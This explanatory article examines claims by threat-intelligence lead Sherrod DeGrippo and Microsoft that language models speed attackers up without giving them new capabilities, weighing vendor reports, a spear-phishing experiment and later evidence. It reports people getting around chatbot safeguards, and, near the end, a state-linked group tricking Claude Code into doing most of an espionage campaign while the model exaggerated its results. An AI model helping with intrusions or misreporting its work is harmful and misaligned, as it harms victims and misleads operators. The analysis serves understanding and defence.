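# Sherrod DeGrippo's view that language models make attackers more productive without giving them new capabilities

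## What did Sherrod DeGrippo say about attackers and language models?

Sherrod DeGrippo works in threat intelligence, the study of who carries out cyberattacks and how. In 2024, as director of threat intelligence strategy at Microsoft, she said in several interviews that attackers used large language models (LLMs) much as everyone else did. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that can write, translate, summarise and produce computer code. She said attackers used LLMs to look things up, improve their writing and get help with small programs. Microsoft had announced in February of that year that it had not yet seen any particularly new kind of attack result from this use. Together, the two statements give the view that LLMs make attackers more productive without giving them new capabilities, though DeGrippo never put it in quite those words, and the differences matter.

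DeGrippo made all her 2024 statements as an employee of Microsoft, which sold security products and was the main backer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. She had by then spent about 20 years in information security, mostly at companies that sell it, as she said in the Microsoft Azure Security Podcast's *Episode 95* (2024). She also hosted the company's Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, and still gave her title as director in its episode *A Peek Inside Microsoft's Global Fight Against Cyber Threats* (2025). By the spring of 2026, when she was a guest on the FBI's *Ahead of the Threat*, she was general manager of global threat intelligence. Joseph (2026), in Cyber Magazine, reported her move that summer to Palo Alto Networks, a rival security company. Its profile page, *Sherrod DeGrippo*, lists her as vice president of threat intelligence at Unit 42, its research and response arm.

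### What threat intelligence analysts do

DeGrippo compares threat intelligence to learning about burglars in your neighborhood. Even if nobody has broken into your house, you can learn who has tried, what they look like, what car they drive and which other houses on the street they have robbed. This doesn't in itself make your house safer, but you know what to guard against. For the same reason, she considers a bare list of malicious files to be data, which becomes threat intelligence only when a trained analyst has worked out what it means.

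A threat actor is a person or group that carries out cyberattacks. Analysts mostly sort threat actors into state-backed groups, which work for a government or take direction from one, usually to spy, and criminal groups, which want money. The distinction helps organizations decide where to focus their defenses. DeGrippo gives the example of a retail chain, which holds little that a foreign intelligence service would want and should focus mostly on defending against fraud and crime.

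Since April 2023, Microsoft has named the groups it tracks after the weather (Microsoft, 2023). The second word of a name gives the country or the motive. Blizzard means Russia, Sleet means North Korea, Sandstorm means Iran, Typhoon means China, and Tempest means the group is after money. The first word distinguishes groups within a family, so Forest Blizzard and Cadet Blizzard are two different Russian groups.

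### Her statements in 2024

Sherrod DeGrippo made her clearest statement in August 2024, in an interview with the livestream programme theCUBE at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Asked whether AI had made her work harder, she said it had, and pointed to the report Microsoft had published in February on groups from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. She said threat actors turned to LLMs "primarily in the same way that you or I might", including for research, help with writing, and phishing emails. Microsoft was not seeing them use LLMs to create malware "in any capacity beyond the ways that they were creating malware ...", she said. SiliconANGLE published both remarks on August 8 in *AI's role in defending against global threats* (2024).

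The phrase "you or I" describes the kind of help attackers asked for, but their purposes differed from those of most ordinary users. In the April podcast, DeGrippo had given a longer list of uses, which included studying software vulnerabilities, working out how to manipulate particular targets, hiding attacks from security products, and reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target before or during an attack.

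DeGrippo was talking about the groups in the February report, which were all state-backed. Her own interest is in crime ("I'm a crime girl", she said at Black Hat), but the findings she cited there were about spies and do not necessarily apply to criminals.

In the same interview she said that, for her, the A in AI stood for "acceleration", and that AI was "in many ways just another interface to data". An LLM lets people ask for data in plain language instead of typing commands or clicking through windows and icons. Her example was a criminal or spy who has stolen several terabytes of a company's files. An LLM can go through the files and find conversations in which an executive discusses buying another company. Ordinary search can't find them all, because it looks for a given word or pattern and these conversations don't follow a fixed one.

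She meant the remark to play down the subject a little, and added that tools serve good and evil alike. But her example weakens the point, because by her own account older tools could not do these searches at all. A large enough team of patient readers could have done them without AI, but no gang was going to read terabytes of stolen email by hand. DeGrippo presented such searches as something she expected to see. She had said much the same around the end of May, in CTech's *China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are leveraging ChatGPT for their needs*, where she imagined attackers combing old stolen data for flirtatious messages to use as blackmail.

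She made her most careful statement on malware in that earlier interview. She told the Israeli news site that state-backed groups used ChatGPT "just as any of us would", and that Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had created malware with it. She added that it was hard to be sure, because nobody can tell from a piece of code whether ChatGPT or a human developer wrote it. This caveat is missing from the Black Hat version, and it weakens that version a good deal. If AI-written malware looks like any other malware, a malware analyst would report seeing nothing new whether or not attackers were using AI to write it.

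Her other appearances that year were consistent with this view. Early in 2024 she discussed state-backed hackers' experiments with AI on Safe Mode, a cybersecurity news outlet's podcast, in the episode *Sherrod DeGrippo on APT groups experimenting with AI*. (APT, short for "advanced persistent threat", is a loose industry term for a capable and persistent group, usually a state-backed one.) In late August, on her own show, in *Black Basta and the Use of LLMs by Threat Actors*, she called AI "just another tool" and said that defenders had always had to think about how attackers use the tools available to them. In the same episode, her colleague Anna Seitz, a Microsoft security researcher, said that there were "no novel or unique campaigns" involving LLMs "at the moment".

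### What Microsoft and others said

Microsoft had put this view in writing before any of these dated interviews. On February 14, 2024, it published its findings on five state-backed groups that had used OpenAI's services. The company wrote that the groups' behaviour was consistent with attackers treating AI as "another productivity tool". It said that Microsoft and OpenAI had "not yet observed particularly novel or unique AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques". A technique is a specific way of achieving one step of an attack, such as stealing a password with a fake login page. Microsoft also said that it had found no significant attacks that employed "the LLMs we monitor closely", and described what it had seen as "early-stage, incremental moves".

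These sentences are heavily qualified. "Yet" limits the finding to the period before publication, "particularly" leaves room for techniques that were somewhat new, and "we monitor closely" excludes every model that the two companies could not watch. The Associated Press story by Bajak (2024), *Microsoft says US rivals are beginning to use generative AI*, omitted the "yet". It called the techniques an emerging threat but reported that they were neither "particularly novel or unique". CyberScoop's *State-backed hackers are experimenting with OpenAI models* kept the "yet" and called LLMs hackers' "latest hot productivity tool".

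OpenAI published its own account the same day, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). It said that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". That is a claim about what the models could do for an attacker, whereas Microsoft's was about what attackers had done with them. Attackers can fail to use a tool to its full potential, so Microsoft could have been right even if OpenAI was wrong.

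Tom Burt, then Microsoft's vice president for customer security, told Reuters that day, "We really saw them just using this technology like any other user." He also said that neither company had seen cyber spies make any breakthroughs. Insurance Journal carried the story. A reader could easily credit the quotation to DeGrippo, but her similar "you or I" remark came six months later. Burt and DeGrippo were describing the same research, so their agreement does not amount to two independent findings.

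### Three claims inside one view

The view is easier to test in parts. One part is that attackers use LLMs for research, writing, translation and help with code. Model owners who keep records of what attackers asked can check whether this is true for their own models.

Another part of DeGrippo's claim is that all this use has produced nothing new. Testing that requires a comparison with what attackers could do before, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as new. Microsoft's own publication reported no particularly novel techniques, but it ended with a list of nine "LLM-themed" tactics and techniques for inclusion in the public catalogues of attack methods kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The list included "LLM-informed reconnaissance" and "LLM-supported social engineering" (social engineering is the manipulation of people rather than machines). These findings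 are consistent if the items on the list are read as old steps done with new help, though someone else could fairly call them new.

The last part of the view is that LLMs will remain only an aid to productivity. Only later events can test this, and it is doubtful that DeGrippo ever held it. In April 2024 she said that attackers were still experimenting and would probably "go deeper and deeper" and get better at it, though she thought defenders were well ahead. The next month she took part in a discussion with two colleagues, Fanta Orr and Jeremy Dallman. Microsoft's summary, *Emerging AI tactics in use by threat actors*, reports that they had seen no full-blown AI-driven attacks but agreed it was "only a matter of time". The 2024 statements therefore describe what Microsoft had observed so far. A new kind of attack in 2026 would make them outdated, which the word "yet" allowed for, but would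 not show that they were false when she made them. By August 2026 Unit 42, the team she later joined, was warning that AI had shifted the balance of power towards attackers (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*).

### Three meanings of "new"

Most disagreement about the novelty claim comes from people using "new" in different senses.

A technique is *new to the world* if no attacker or researcher was known to have used it before. For example, putting up a fake login page to collect passwords was new to the world only the first time someone did it. Very few techniques meet this standard, and successful attackers seldom need one that does. In the August podcast episode, another of DeGrippo's colleagues, Daria Pop, described the methods behind Black Basta, then one of the leading brands of ransomware (malware that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays). Pop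 said the methods had been around for years, and DeGrippo agreed that they were "tried and true".

A technique is *new to the actor* if it was already known but the group using it could not carry it out without AI. For example, if a gang of swindlers with no programmer gets an LLM to write a working password-stealing program, the gang gains an ability even though such programs already existed. DeGrippo's own use of ChatGPT, which she described in the same episode, is a harmless parallel. She said she is not a developer, so when people post snippets of code online, she pastes them into ChatGPT and asks what they really do. This is ordinary use, but it lets her do something she would otherwise need a programmer for. Attackers who use an LLM "in the same way that you or I might" can therefore still gain an ability.

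*New in execution* describes known techniques carried out with a speed, scale or autonomy that human operators could not match. Attackers usually do this with an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools and limited human direction. For example, Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked attackers who set autonomous agents to break into several kinds of system. The agents used standard tools and did much of the work a human operator would otherwise have done.

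A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Attackers have hunted for such flaws for decades, so finding another is not a technique new to the world, even though the flaw itself is new in the sense that nobody had fixed it. Finding one can be new to the actor, if the group could never have done so unaided. If an AI system finds flaws faster than any human team could, that is new in execution.

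The 2024 statements use different baselines for what counts as new. Microsoft's "novel or unique" most naturally means new to the world. DeGrippo's remark about malware compares attackers with their own past, so it claims that nothing was new to the actor. That is the stronger denial, since a group can learn a great deal without inventing anything. She had qualified it in May, when she said that nobody could tell who or what had written the code. She made no such denial about execution, and her own word for what AI did was "acceleration". She did not say in 2024 how much acceleration it takes before an old attack becomes a different problem.

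## What evidence supported the claim in 2024, and what could it not show?

Almost all the evidence came from the study that Microsoft and OpenAI published in February 2024. It described in fair detail what five state-backed groups had asked OpenAI's models to do. It did not show whether other attackers, or the same groups using other models, were doing anything more inventive.

### How the study worked

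Attackers need servers, web addresses and email accounts, which analysts call infrastructure. Groups often reuse it, so analysts can use it to recognize a group. By early 2024 Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state-backed groups and 50 ransomware groups. For the study, Microsoft took infrastructure it had already tied to known groups and gave OpenAI the details, to look for those groups among OpenAI's users. The companies then examined what the matching accounts had asked for and disabled the accounts.

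Microsoft described the search in a single sentence and did not explain how a hacker's server can be linked to a ChatGPT account. Two other cases give some idea. Later in 2024, while investigating failed attempts to break into its own employees' accounts, OpenAI found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure as the attackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

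This evidence is unusually direct because investigators had the attackers' own questions, whereas they normally have to infer an attacker's thinking from traces on a victim's computer. But they could not tell from the questions how often a group asked them or whether the answers were useful. Neither company would say how many accounts it had suspended or how much activity it had seen, according to Satter's *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran using its AI tools* (2024). So the finding that Forest Blizzard researched radar could describe a unit's daily practice or a few questions from one officer.

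### What the five groups asked for

Many of the requests could have come from any office worker or programmer, but others fit less easily with DeGrippo's "you or I". For example, several groups wanted help with lures, which are messages written to trick a target into clicking, replying or giving up information.

| Group | Linked to | Requests anyone might make | Requests that strain the comparison |
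|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Satellite and radar research, basic scripting | None reported |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Basic scripting, web technologies, a known software flaw | Finding experts to target, drafting lures |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | App and web development, fixing errors | Drafting lures, avoiding detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Translation, scripting, learning about security tools | Help manipulating targets, commands for use after a break-in |
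| Salmon Typhoon | China | Search-style questions, translation, coding errors | Concealment, apparently malicious code (refused) |

Forest Blizzard, better known as Fancy Bear, is part of Russian military intelligence. It asked language models about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and for help with scripts (short programs that automate a task). An engineering student might have made the same requests. CyberScoop pointed out that the group could conceivably use the answers to plan attacks on satellite communications in Ukraine, which Russian hackers are known to target. Microsoft thought the group was trying out a new technology.

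Emerald Sleet spent 2023 posing as universities and charities so that experts on North Korea would email it their views. It used LLMs to find more such experts and to draft text probably meant for lures. It also asked about publicly known software flaws, including one in a Microsoft support tool. System administrators look up such flaws too, because they have to fix them.

Crimson Sandstorm, a group Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, had LLMs write one email that appeared to come from an international development agency and another meant to draw prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. The group also asked for ordinary programming help and tried to get help with turning off antivirus software and writing code that would avoid detection.

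Charcoal Typhoon, whose targets included governments and universities in Taiwan, Mongolia and France, asked language models for translations and help with its tools. It also asked for commands to gain deeper access to a system, which Microsoft considered typical of the stage after a break-in.

Salmon Typhoon, which has a history of targeting American defense contractors, mostly used the models as a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, notable individuals and other hacking groups. It also had them translate technical papers and find mistakes in code. When the group asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused.

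DeGrippo's comparison therefore fits most of the list. It fits the rest only if "you or I" includes people who break into computers for a living. Some of them do so legally, because companies pay them to test their defenses, and they ask much the same questions about avoiding detection. But if the comparison includes such people, we can learn very little from it about how dangerous the help was.

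OpenAI's account also made the activity sound milder than Microsoft's did. OpenAI wrote that Crimson Sandstorm had been "researching common ways malware could evade detection", while Microsoft said the group had tried to develop code for that purpose. OpenAI also left out Charcoal Typhoon's commands for use after a break-in and the refusal of Salmon Typhoon's request.

### From "not observed" to "not happening"

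Microsoft had not observed any particularly novel technique. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely Microsoft was to detect such a technique if one existed, and there are several reasons to think it might have missed one.

The companies could see activity only on their own models. CyberScoop judged that the study probably captured only part of what foreign hackers were trying, because a group exploring OpenAI's closely monitored service was probably also experimenting with open models, which are harder to track. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, which leaves no record with its maker. A spy loses little if an American company learns that he needed help with a script, but he has good reason to keep a new idea off its servers, so the study was most likely to catch the least novel uses.

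The search also started from groups that Microsoft already knew, so it would have missed a group that nobody had identified. It could easily have missed a known group that kept its ChatGPT accounts separate from the rest of its infrastructure, as a careful group would.

Microsoft called the five groups a sample, but this limits the evidence less than it might seem. Microsoft chose them to illustrate the techniques it thought the industry most needed to track, so it had no obvious reason to leave out striking examples. Its statement that it had found no significant attacks also covered all its research with OpenAI, not only these five groups.

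Because a model refused a request from Salmon Typhoon, the study can't be read as a measure of what LLMs were able to do for an attacker. If safeguards stopped the group from getting what it wanted, they partly explain the lack of novelty, and the same group might have done better with an open model that had no safeguards. One refusal is weak evidence for this, and Microsoft did not say how many other requests the models had refused or what the model could have written if it had complied.

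Microsoft could fairly reply that it never claimed to have measured that, and it hedged its findings accordingly. DeGrippo was nearly as careful in August, when she spoke of what "we" were and weren't seeing. This caution supports Microsoft's honesty, but readers still can't conclude from the study that attackers had gained nothing new.

### What the models could do

A better argument for that conclusion is that if the best models of the time could not help hackers much, it hardly matters which models they were using. This argument doesn't require observing attackers.

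Before the study, OpenAI had worked with outside security experts to test GPT-4, then its leading model, against publicly available tools that did not use AI. Its "limited, incremental" verdict came from those tests. CyberScoop described the two companies' models as widely recognized to be among the most advanced on the market, so open models were unlikely to offer much more, even without safeguards. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI was judging its own product. It also supports the claim only for early 2024, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models have long since surpassed it.

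Researchers who don't sell AI models reached a similar view. *Hacking with AI* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, examined what generative AI could add to each stage of a cyberattack. It found clear benefits in social engineering and in the speed and scale of information gathering, but less evidence of meaningful new capabilities at other stages. For instance, LLMs did not appear to find software flaws better than existing tools, though DFRLab warned that this could change.

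DFRLab also ran a small experiment in June 2023. Four people, three of whom had never written code, spent a week on online hacking games with help from either ChatGPT or Google Search. ChatGPT helped novices produce working code and commands faster, but they were poorly equipped to notice its mistakes. Its safeguards made it less useful to them, though even they found ways around them. The sample was too small to settle much, but the result suggests that both the model's limits and its safeguards were holding attackers back, a point the refusal to Salmon Typhoon had left unclear.

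### The critics of the time

Some outside experts thought the calm tone overlooked the longer-term danger. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI*, quoted Edward Amoroso, a New York University professor and former chief security officer of AT&T. Amoroso accepted that LLMs might not pose an immediately obvious threat, but predicted that they would become "one of the most powerful weapons in every nation-state military's offense". His forecast doesn't contradict anything Microsoft reported, and by May DeGrippo and her colleagues were themselves saying that AI-driven attacks were only a matter of time.

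Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran who helped found the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, asked why Microsoft did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". Microsoft's post did recommend one of its own AI products, Copilot for Security, to defenders. But McGraw's objection was to Microsoft's business, and it gives no reason to think the findings false. Microsoft stood to gain if the danger looked small, because it was OpenAI's main backer, but also if the danger looked large, because it sold security products.

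Microsoft's policy was also a little hard to reconcile with its findings. On the day of the study, it banned state-backed hackers from its AI products, but Satter reported that the ban did not cover its search engine, Bing. If the hackers were using LLMs "like any other user", as Tom Burt told him, it is not obvious why they should lose the chatbot and keep the search engine. Burt justified the difference by saying the technology was "both new and incredibly powerful". So Microsoft was already treating LLMs as more than another productivity tool, at least as a precaution.

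### The same finding in 2025

OpenAI kept publishing such cases, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including fraud and propaganda operations. Its report that month reached much the same conclusion as in 2024. The people OpenAI banned were mostly fitting AI into their existing methods, and it found no evidence that its models had given attackers "novel offensive capabilities".

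The cases support this. A scam center, very probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to write material for its frauds, draw up schedules, and assign desks and dormitory places. A set of Chinese-language accounts produced polite phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, repeatedly adjusting the tone, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. OpenAI thought these operators were competent but unsophisticated, and that their gains were fewer language errors and quicker fixes when something failed.

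The report also covered Russian-speaking criminals, so it was broader than the 2024 study of state-backed groups. The criminals used ChatGPT to develop and refine malware for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. The model refused openly malicious requests, but they still got help with code that also had legitimate uses. Some of the code from the Chinese-language accounts resembled malware that security companies were already tracking. At Black Hat in August 2024, DeGrippo had said that Microsoft wasn't seeing LLMs change how attackers created malware. By late 2025, OpenAI had good evidence that criminals were using ChatGPT to help them create it, though the malware was of familiar kinds.

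OpenAI counted help as novel only if it gave the criminals something they "could not otherwise have obtained from multiple publicly available resources". This was a demanding test, and not every gang can use those resources, so help that OpenAI didn't count as novel could still be new to a particular gang.

The visibility problem also remained. The Chinese-language operators had asked ChatGPT about automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead. CyberScoop had suspected something similar in 2024. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, told reporters that when attackers use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one of them. OpenAI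 warned again in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. A company that sees only the planning or only the translation is unlikely to notice if the combined operation amounts to a new capability.

In one investigation of Chinese state-linked groups, OpenAI said it had "unusually broad visibility" into how they worked, from building tools to researching targets' systems, and it still found no novel capabilities. This is better evidence than the 2024 study offered because the investigators could follow more of the operation, though only as far as the groups relied on OpenAI's models.

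## How had her account changed by 2026, and can productivity alone be dangerous?

At the start of 2026 DeGrippo still doubted that most attackers would do anything remarkable with AI. In 2024 she had based that doubt on what Microsoft could see, but now she based it on what attackers want. By March she was reporting malware written by AI, though in 2024 she had said Microsoft wasn't seeing any.

### The argument from attacker psychology

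DeGrippo said on January 28 in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Fact vs Hype* (2026) that threat actors, even many of the sophisticated ones, generally "stop once they get what they want". She said an AI-written email that is passable and brings in money is good enough for them, so she didn't think they would push AI "to the edge of the possible". She made an exception for a few "apex predator" groups, which she considered rarer and more dangerous.

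Her colleague Crane Hassold, a Microsoft security researcher, offered the Nigerian prince scam as an example. It has been around for about 30 years, and some of the emails have barely changed since 2005, because they still make money.

This explains well why old scams survive, but it doesn't show that attackers will make little use of AI. DeGrippo also said that they take "the path of least resistance". Where AI is the easiest path, even a lazy attacker will use more of it. She was also reasoning about motives, with little evidence of what gangs were doing. She wondered whether ransomware bosses were pressing their staff to use AI, and jokingly asked for more leaked chat logs to find out.

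Hassold added that AI is only as good as its training data, which consists of things that already exist, so he dismissed the fear of attackers producing zero-days "right and left" with ChatGPT. As evidence, he said ChatGPT is bad at inventing funny names for fantasy football teams. DeGrippo said she completely agreed.

This argument was weak even in January. A zero-day is usually a familiar kind of programming mistake in a place where nobody has looked yet. Finding one takes patience and knowledge of past mistakes, and training on existing material helps with the second. Chloé Messdaghi, an AI governance specialist on the same episode, had already said that attackers were using AI to automate the search for flaws. Two months later, the security veterans Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos told CyberScoop that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security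 leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). Hassold's argument could apply at most to entirely new techniques, and the football names aren't much evidence for that either.

Hassold's other argument is a stronger challenge to DeGrippo's view. He estimated that 90% to 95% of threat actors are after money and want to do as little work as possible for it. State-backed groups care about completing a mission, whatever time and effort it takes, and they can afford to build their own tools. He therefore expected them to invest more in AI than criminals would. DeGrippo called this "a really good point". If Hassold was right, her argument from psychology is weakest for state-backed groups, which were the subject of the findings she had cited in 2024.

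But state-backed groups may also settle for "good enough". DeGrippo's colleagues who track North Korea said in March that its scrappier groups had taken up AI before the more bureaucratic intelligence units, roughly the opposite of what Hassold predicted. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) still described uneven adoption in October. North Korea is an odd test case, though, because some of its state hackers are also after money.

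### What she revised in March and April

Six weeks after the psychology episode, in the podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026), DeGrippo asked two colleagues whether attackers were using malware written entirely by AI. One answered "One hundred percent". DeGrippo then restated this, saying that threat actors "use AI to create end-to-end malware written by AI".

In May 2024 DeGrippo had cautioned that nobody can tell AI-written code from a human's. Neither she nor her colleagues explained on the show how they had got around this. They did discuss a related problem. Analysts often recognize a group by its programmers' habits, and AI-written code doesn't show any. DeGrippo called this "an anonymizing function for code".

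Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), published on April 2, states the revised view most fully. Its author, probably DeGrippo, wrote in the first person about speaking at RSAC, a large security conference, in late March. The table's 2026 entries come from this post, except the one on malware, which comes from the podcast.

| Question | DeGrippo or Microsoft in 2024 | March and April 2026 |
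|---|---|---|
| Are the techniques new? | Nothing "particularly novel or unique" | They "have not fundamentally changed" |
| Does AI change how attackers make malware? | Not that Microsoft had seen | Yes, AI writes some of it from start to finish |
| What does AI do for an attack? | "Acceleration" | "Upgrading" as well as accelerating |
| Who can carry out sophisticated attacks? | No claim | Far more people, because the barrier "has collapsed" |
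| Who runs the attack? | No full-blown AI-driven attacks seen | Typically still a human |

Only the answers about techniques and human control stayed much the same. In its claim about the barrier, the post conceded that AI can give attackers abilities new to them. It said that attacks which once took the resources of a state or an organized gang were now open to "a motivated individual with the right tools". It also said that the "precision, velocity, and volume" of attacks had changed, which comes close to conceding that they were new in execution. None of this contradicts the line about techniques.

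"Collapsed" is a strong word, though, and the post's main example, Tycoon2FA, doesn't support it very well. Tycoon2FA was a phishing service that criminals could rent by subscription. It sent tens of millions of emails a month, and Microsoft linked it to nearly 100,000 compromised organizations since 2023. Its customers could break into accounts even when the owner used multifactor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. The service put a sophisticated attack within reach of unsophisticated people, but it did so by renting out the tools. The author compared AI's effect to this business without crediting AI for the business itself.

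Microsoft used stronger language later in the year. In its *Digital Defense Report* (2026), two other executives, Terrell Cox and Mike Yeh, wrote that AI had compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes".

### Why old techniques can do more harm

The main objection to the 2024 view is that attackers can do more damage without new techniques by working faster, reaching more victims, or handing the work to people who could not have done it before.

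CyberStrikeAI, a free attack tool apparently written largely by one person, is an example of the last of these. SC Media pointed out that the tools inside it "aren't new". Combining dozens of them used to take a skilled operator, but AI now runs them in sequence, from reconnaissance to breaking in. Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier had raised the same worry in Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) and described such tools as "increasingly free for anyone to use". They also cited researchers who had quickly reproduced hundreds of known flaws from public information. Such work shortens the delay that defenders usually count on between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it.

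A higher volume of attacks also does harm because a limited number of people know how to clean up after them. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, reported that Greg Davison spent a weekend in November 2026 taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks, and found that the response firms he called for help were at capacity. One person's experience over a weekend is weak evidence of a surge, but if every responder is busy, even an ordinary attack can do severe damage.

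### Working through the phishing figures

The April post includes figures that show how scale works, although the author miscalculated the increase. The author wrote that AI-assisted phishing was reaching click-through rates (the share of recipients who click the link) of 54%, compared with roughly 12% for more traditional campaigns, and called this a 450% increase. Out of 1,000 recipients, 540 would click instead of about 120, which is 4.5 times as many, or an increase of 350%.

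Suppose that AI also lets the attackers send three times as many messages, and that the click-through rate stays at 54%. Their 3,000 messages would get 1,620 clicks, which is 13.5 times the original 120. The attackers would still be sending emails with links, as they have for decades.

The two percentages are much weaker evidence than they appear. The author presented them as something Microsoft was seeing in phishing operations, but they almost certainly come from an experiment. Microsoft (2025) had reported the same rates in its *Digital Defense Report*, where it correctly called the difference "a 4.5x increase". In the same paragraph, it cited *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), for a claim about profits. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported exactly these rates in that study and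 gave the improvement as 350%. On the web page for its report, Microsoft (2025) instead called AI-driven phishing "three times more effective".

Microsoft would have struggled to measure these click rates in real attacks anyway, because it would have needed to know which emails AI wrote. Hassold had explained in January that nobody can tell this from a well-written email, since well-written phishing emails are much older than ChatGPT.

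For the experiment, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people on and around university campuses. They told them to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly divided them into four groups:

- The control group got an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. 12% clicked.
- The next group got an email that human experts had written to appeal to students and researchers. 54% clicked.
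- For another group, an AI tool looked up each person online and wrote them a personal message. 54% clicked.
- The last group got messages from the same tool, but a human could correct them first. 56% clicked.

So the AI did no better than the human experts. The jump from 12% to 54% probably came more from suiting the email to its reader than from using AI. Earlier research cited in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had already found that personalized phishing generally works better. The groups also had only about 25 people each. Three people in the control group clicked, and one more click there would have cut the ratio of the two click rates from 4.5 to about 3.4.

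The AI's advantage was its low cost. When the researchers did the tool's job by hand for four targets, it took them about 34 minutes per target. The tool did it for about four cents per target. At those rates, 1,000 personalized emails would take a skilled person about 14 working weeks, or cost $40 with AI. This comparison overstates AI's advantage a little, because the human experts got their 54% by sending everyone in the group the same email, though the researchers doubted that this would work on a larger and more varied audience.

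These costs also count against Hassold's remark that AI "doesn't really do much" for attackers who want money. By DeGrippo's own account of attacker psychology, someone who wants the most profit for the least work will use a tool that replaces 14 weeks of labor for $40.

### What familiar defenses can do

If the techniques are old, defenders already know a lot about stopping them. On the January podcast, Hassold argued that AI changes only the text of a phishing email. (The transcript labels these lines as DeGrippo's, but they are almost certainly Hassold's.) Defenders can still detect the servers that host the fake login page or the malware, because those stay the same. A filter that checks where a link leads works equally well on clumsy and polished messages.

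Defenders can also use AI to judge the text itself. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, rate 381 emails. It caught 97% of the 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. No office would accept a filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten, yet such a filter would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

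Multifactor authentication (MFA) can keep an attacker out even after a victim gives away a password. In its 2025 report, Microsoft said MFA stops over 99% of identity-based attacks, but it recommended phishing-resistant MFA because Tycoon2FA's customers had gotten around some other versions.

Several other experts made the same case about attacks by agents. They told CyberScoop in September 2026 that established security controls could largely manage the threat (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). Attackers who use agents also trade stealth for speed, according to *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026). Losing stealth makes them easier to catch if someone is watching.

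The speed of attacks may have changed less than it seems. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that most people can't see inside attackers' operations, so they speculate about what AI might automate without knowing what attackers had already automated. Networks of hijacked computers have scanned the internet for easy victims for years without AI. This fairly corrects the objection about speed but doesn't address the one about access. It also barely applies to personalized phishing, because the old software could send a million identical emails but couldn't look up each recipient first.

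More attacks can also succeed even if familiar defenses stop the same share as before. In the phishing illustration, a filter that blocks 90% of messages would reduce the 120 clicks to 12 and the 1,620 clicks to 162, so the attackers would still get 13.5 times as many. The filter would have to block more than 99% of messages to bring the clicks back down to 12. That could be hard if attackers also use AI to vary the servers and web addresses that Hassold's kind of detection depends on. In March, DeGrippo mentioned setting up servers and registering web addresses as jobs that agents might do for attackers.

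## Have state-backed groups since gained new capabilities from AI?

AI has made state-backed groups faster since 2024 and has probably given some of the weaker ones abilities they lacked. No public case firmly shows one of them using AI to invent an attack technique. In the best-known case, a spying campaign from September 2025, an AI system did most of the hacking.

### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

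Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it labeled GTG-1002. The group built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and tricked the model into helping it target roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

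A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, and waited for approval before attacking. People also approved the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network and made the final decision on which data to take. Claude worked mostly alone between these decisions. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

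That estimate may be too high. Anthropic based it on the volume and timing of activity it could see, so it would have missed anything the operators did without Claude. They probably did a fair amount of work that way, because Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic wrote that the operators had to check all of Claude's claims carefully, which is hard to fit into two to ten minutes. Either they checked less thoroughly, or they did much of the checking where Anthropic couldn't see it.

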